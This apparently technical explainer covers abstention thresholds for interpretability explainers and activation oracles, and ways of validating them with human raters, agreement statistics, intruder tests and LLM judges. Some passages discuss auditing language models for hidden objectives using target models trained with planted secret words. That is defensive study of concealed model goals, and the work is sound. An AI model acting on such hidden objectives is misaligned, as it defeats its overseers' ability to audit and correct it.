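A threshold on the original model beat both R-Tuning, which teaches a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Combining accuracy training with a probe beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but nearly all of the advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the combination was slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

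The larger difference is that a threshold gives more control over coverage. By the cost rule, a model trained with TruthRL's rewards should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 0.5. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 should move that point to 0.75, and lowering it to −0.5 should move it to 0.25. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with these rewards, coverage hardly changed. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, it was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% with abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. In eight of the nine combinations, it varied by less than five points. Changing a threshold takes no training and can produce any coverage the score allows.

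Nobody appears to have run this comparison on an explainer. If the result carries over, developers of activation oracles should train them to give better answers and leave abstention to a threshold. They would also need to reset the threshold after each round of training. Training for accuracy often made the Llama model's semantic entropy and token probabilities worse at separating right from wrong answers. Only the probe stayed fairly stable, and the researchers refitted it each time.

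### Choosing without labels

Torrielli and colleagues consider the search for an unknown hidden objective the most important case for auditing, but the auditor then has no labelled examples of that objective. They recommend using the scores only to decide which explanations to check first. The auditor's available time, rather than a threshold, then determines how many are checked. An auditor with time to check 50 explanations takes the 50 with the highest scores.

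An automated system can't work this way, because it has to show or withhold each explanation as it arrives. The safest starting point is the agreement share at a temperature of 1.0, which had an ECE of at most 0.177 on the four oracles tested. With c = 4b, the threshold is 0.8, and a cautious designer could add 0.177 to it. The new threshold of about 0.98 would require all twenty answers to agree. This is only a rough precaution, because the ECE is an average and the error at high shares could be larger.

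Labels can also come from target models trained with known secrets. Torrielli and colleagues trained forty such models, each in about two hours on a single GPU. Testing a score on these labels before an audit can reveal severe overconfidence but can't guarantee an error rate for the audit, because a deliberately planted word may be much easier or harder to find than an objective the model acquired in training.

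Once the system is running, a person can check some of the explanations it shows, if there is a way to tell which are right. To put an upper bound on the error rate, the checks must cover a random sample of everything shown, because the 60 highest-scoring explanations could all be correct while many just above the threshold are wrong.

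## Checking the decision against human judgement

Feature labels, unlike answers in the secret-word game, have no answer key, so checking whether a threshold withholds the right labels requires people to judge them. The result depends on which labels the raters judge, which texts they see and how much they agree with each other.

### Rating withheld labels as well as shown ones

Suppose an explainer labels 1,000 features, of which 300 have labels that pass a threshold on the agreement share and are shown. The other 700 labels are withheld. Raters judge a random sample of the shown labels and call 90% of the sample good. Both invented cases below fit that result.

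| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Selective risk | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good labels among the 300 shown | 270 | 270 |
| Good labels among the 700 withheld | 280 | 35 |
| Fraction of all good labels withheld | 51% | 11% |
| AUROC of the decision | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row treats the decision as a score with two values, "show" and "withhold". In case A, the threshold withholds more good labels than it shows, and raters who judge only the shown labels would not see this. *Self-explaining SAE features* has the same limitation, because it removed features with low self-similarity before collecting ratings.

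A sound check samples labels from both groups and weights the ratings. If raters judge 100 labels from each group, each shown label stands for three labels and each withheld label for seven. In case A, raters would call about 90 of the shown labels and 40 of the withheld ones good. Weighting these ratings lowers the estimated share of good labels from 65% to 55% and the decision's estimated AUROC from 0.77 to 0.71. Estimating the AUROC of the agreement share itself requires the same weights and a sample that covers the full range of scores.

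For a withheld label, the raters judge the most common answer, which the reader would have seen at a lower threshold. The raters should get the shown and withheld labels in random order, without the scores. A rater who knows that the explainer gave the same label ten times out of ten would probably be more likely to accept it, and the score would then seem to predict a rating that it had influenced.

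The sample also has to be fairly large. With 100 good and 100 bad labels, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, even before weighting. A sample of that size is enough to tell a useful score from chance but not to choose between two similar scores.

### Which texts the raters see

Many human studies of neuron descriptions show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only recall, the fraction of activating inputs that the description covers. If a neuron responds to dogs, the description "animals" fits all the images that activate it most strongly, even though the neuron doesn't respond to cats or horses. This is a serious flaw for a study of abstention, because broad labels are also easy to repeat. Raters would approve them, the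 agreement share would be high, and the threshold would look better than it is.

Raters need texts from the whole range of activations and texts that do not activate the feature. Some of the non-activating texts should be near misses. If the feature activates on "stop" after "don't", for example, a near miss is a text that contains "stop" but not after "don't".

The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), avoids asking for an overall verdict. Each rater sees a description and 15 images and selects the images that contain the concept, without learning how the neuron responded. A program then correlates the raters' answers with the activations:

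ρ = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over all N images. A description that is too broad lowers the correlation, because raters find the concept in images that don't activate the neuron.

Rating all 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600. A small random sample would be cheap but might contain no image with the concept, because most concepts are rare. The researchers therefore used an inexpensive image model to estimate which images contain the concept, and favoured images that should contribute most to the correlation. They then reweighted the ratings to correct for this choice. The method needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

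The main study tested five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, producing 1,000 descriptions. It used 180 images and three raters per description and cost $2,160 in total. Even the best method had an average correlation of about 0.2. Two recent methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to overly specific descriptions based on the images that activated the neurons most strongly. The scores may not carry over to language models, but the same design would work with texts. In a study of abstention, it would give each label a score that the raters could not have adjusted to fit their expectations.

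### How far raters agree

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the fraction of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the fraction expected if each rater had given the same number of "good" ratings at random. Suppose two raters each judge 200 labels, call 80% of them good and agree on 170, or 85%. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so

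κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

If each had called only half of the labels good, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

The lower value reflects a real problem for measuring selective risk, which depends on the bad labels. These two raters both reject 25 labels and disagree about 30. The error rate is 12.5% if a label counts as bad only when both reject it, and 27.5% if one rejection is enough. Researchers should choose between these rules before they see the ratings.

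Paid raters can agree much less than this. In the main image study, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.27 for one model and 0.19 for the other. In a smaller test on neurons with clear concepts, the paid raters reached 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the same task. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the raters rather than the images.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, the paid raters were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, a majority vote among such raters produces many false positives. The study instead calculates how likely the concept is to be present, given the ratings:

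odds = (β / (1 − β)) · ((1 − η) / η)ʸ⁻ⁿ

where β is the concept's assumed frequency, η is the error rate, and y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" ratings. With β = 0.05 and η = 0.23, two "yes" ratings out of three give a probability of only 15%, and three out of three give 66%. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain.

### How rating errors limit the AUROC

If raters make mistakes, even a perfect confidence score will disagree with some of their ratings. Let a be the fraction of labels rated good that really are good, and b the fraction of labels rated bad that really are bad. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

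measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

The two raters with a kappa of 0.53 would get the results they did if 86% of the labels were good and each rater independently misjudged 8% of the good labels and 8% of the bad ones. Then a is 0.99, but b is only 0.65, because good labels are so common that a few mistakes about them make up a third of the "bad" ratings. With one such rater, a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of 0.82, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of 0.72. A majority vote among three such raters would raise the measured AUROC of a perfect score from 0.82 to 0.95.

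Rater mistakes also distort the measured selective risk. If 5% of the shown labels are wrong, a rater who misjudges 8% of labels will reject about 12% of those shown.

The formula fails if raters' mistakes are related to the score. For example, raters may be lenient towards vague labels, which also tend to have a high agreement share, so the measured AUROC could be higher than the true one. One way to test for leniency is to mix in decoys, such as labels from other features and deliberately vague labels. If raters accept 30% of the decoys, their approval of the real labels is weak evidence.

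### Spotting the text that does not belong

A different kind of test measures whether people can see a pattern in a feature's activations without being given a label. In Paulo and Belrose's *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), the rater sees five short texts. Four activate the same feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. The activating tokens are highlighted, and the intruder has about as many highlights, placed at random. The rater has to identify the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

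The researchers took the test themselves on 105 sparse autoencoder features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. To reduce learning from one question to the next, they shuffled the features and hid the activation strengths. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30%, close to chance, for one in seven. The accuracy for any single feature is a rough estimate, because a person usually answered only 10 to 20 questions about it.

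On the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy per feature had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human results. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The choice of model matters, since the scores of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B correlated at only 0.52 with the human scores.

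Paulo and Belrose also compared the human results with automated scores for the features' labels. Fuzzing scores, which are based on highlighted words, correlated with human accuracy at 0.77, while detection scores correlated at 0.48. Some of that gap could come from poor labels for features that people find clear. A threshold on the detection score would still often withhold labels for features in which people can see a pattern.

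The intruder test doesn't show whether a particular label is right, but it could help sort the withheld labels. If people do no better than guessing on a feature, the explainer had little to describe and withholding was probably correct. If people find the intruder nine times in ten, the feature has a pattern that the explainer failed to name consistently, and it might be worth trying again.

### Model judges in place of people

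A model judge can rate far more labels than people can, but researchers first have to show that its ratings are good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose a test for this that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the model with the remaining people. Suppose Ann and Ben call a label good, Cai calls it bad, and the model calls it good. With Cai left out, the model does better on this item, because it agrees with both Ann and Ben. A tie counts for both sides. Let ρ_f be the fraction of items on which the model does at least as well as the person left out, and ρ_h the fraction on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if a significance test supports

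ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the model. The *winning rate* is the fraction of people whom the model beats, after a correction for running several tests. A winning rate of at least 0.5 justifies using the model.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, applied this test to GPT-4o mini as a judge of what features do to a model's output. They strengthened a feature while the target model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other features. The judge read a description of the first feature and chose which of the three sets of texts it matched. Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features from two language models. With ε = 0.15, the judge's winning rate was 1 (p = 0.03).

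Because of the allowance, a judge could win even with a lower score than the human's, such as ρ_f = 0.80 against ρ_h = 0.90, given enough items, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that their judge did outperform the students. The result also applies only to matching descriptions with generated texts, so using GPT-4o mini to decide whether a label fits the texts that activate a feature would need a new test.

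The test that compares the judge with people should include both shown and withheld labels. If all 100 items had consistent, clear labels, a judge could pass without being tested on the doubtful ones near the threshold. Because the test measures agreement with people rather than truth, a judge that shares their leniency towards vague labels would also pass.

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is hard to arrange for large samples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the model's rating, and checks whether agreement within the mixed group is nearly as high as within the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough.

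### Test items that give away the answer

A judge's ratings are useful only if they depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each activating text was a 17-token passage cut around the strongest activation, so the strongest token was in the middle in 91.3% of these texts. In texts that did not activate the feature, the middle token was almost never highlighted.

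A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted, without reading the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of text) of 0.979. The language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. But a rule that only counts the highlights, and so doesn't depend on their reconstructed positions, still reached 0.969.

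The rule would give a feature the same score whether its label was correct or wrong, so it cannot predict the quality of a label without anyone reading it. It is also unclear whether the language models used this shortcut. They rarely followed the middle token in the 16 items per model where it pointed to the wrong answer, but 16 items are too few to be sure. In a related test, one commercial model predicted activations for 49 features, first on the centred passages and then on passages cut at random positions. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features ranked similarly in both cases, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

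A model trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model on the centred passages without labels, and it scored 83% as high as the same model trained with labels.

Using these scores to decide which labels are correct is risky in a study of abstention. If a label counts as correct when its fuzzing score is above 0.7, then with a judge that relied entirely on the middle token, nearly every label would count as correct, and the selective risk would be close to zero at any abstention threshold. Partial reliance could be harder to notice. The shortcut might work best for features that activate sharply on a single token, and an explainer probably labels those features consistently too. The agreement share would then seem to predict correct labels, even though it and the fuzzing score only reflected how sharply the feature activates.

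A simple control is to score each feature a second time with another feature's label and count the real label as correct only if it does clearly better. On the passages cut at random positions, the commercial model scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score there did depend on the labels. Chen also proposes placing highlights in non-activating texts in the same pattern as in activating ones, but did not test this. Human raters could also learn to look at the middle token, so the texts they see need the same precautions.

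The texts must also be new to the explainer. In a recent version of EleutherAI's testing program, Chen found that the explainer had already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test texts. This overlap would inflate the score of a label that fits only a few particular passages.

### What a person's approval can establish

Even careful raters with good texts judge only how well a label fits those texts, and the feature may do something else in the target model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition but, when strengthened, makes the model write about war. Together, the activating texts and the model's output suggest phrases such as "trade war". A rater who saw only the activating texts would approve a label about business, but a researcher who relied on that label and strengthened the feature to make the model write about business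 would get text about war instead.

This mismatch is common enough to affect averages. On one set of Gemma-2 2B features, descriptions written from activating texts let the judge pick the right set of generated texts 49.2% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Descriptions written from the output tokens that each feature promotes reached 56.5%, although they were worse at predicting which texts activate the feature. Combining both sources gave better results on both tests.

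Six graduate students rated three kinds of description for 100 features from the same model, and their ratings mostly followed this pattern. They preferred descriptions from activating texts when judging what activates a feature, and descriptions from output tokens when judging its effect. But the students may have favoured the activating-text descriptions partly because they judged them against the same data the explainer had used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suspect that people find it hard to notice a feature's subtle effects across many generated texts. If so, human ratings are least reliable for judging a feature's effect, which matters most to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

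Raters have even less evidence for judging an activation oracle's answer, because they can compare it with the target model's text but not with the activation. Their approval can't rule out text inversion, so it mainly shows that the answer is plausible.

None of these human studies compared repeated explanations with ratings, so they don't show whether a high agreement share or low entropy predicts that people will judge an explanation to be good. In the secret-word game, Torrielli and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues checked their results against exact answers, without human raters. Researchers could connect the two kinds of check by giving raters the target model's hints but not the secret word, and asking them to accept or reject the oracle's answers. The fraction of wrong answers that raters accept, especially wrong answers with a high agreement share, would indicate how far to trust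 human approval when no exact answer exists.
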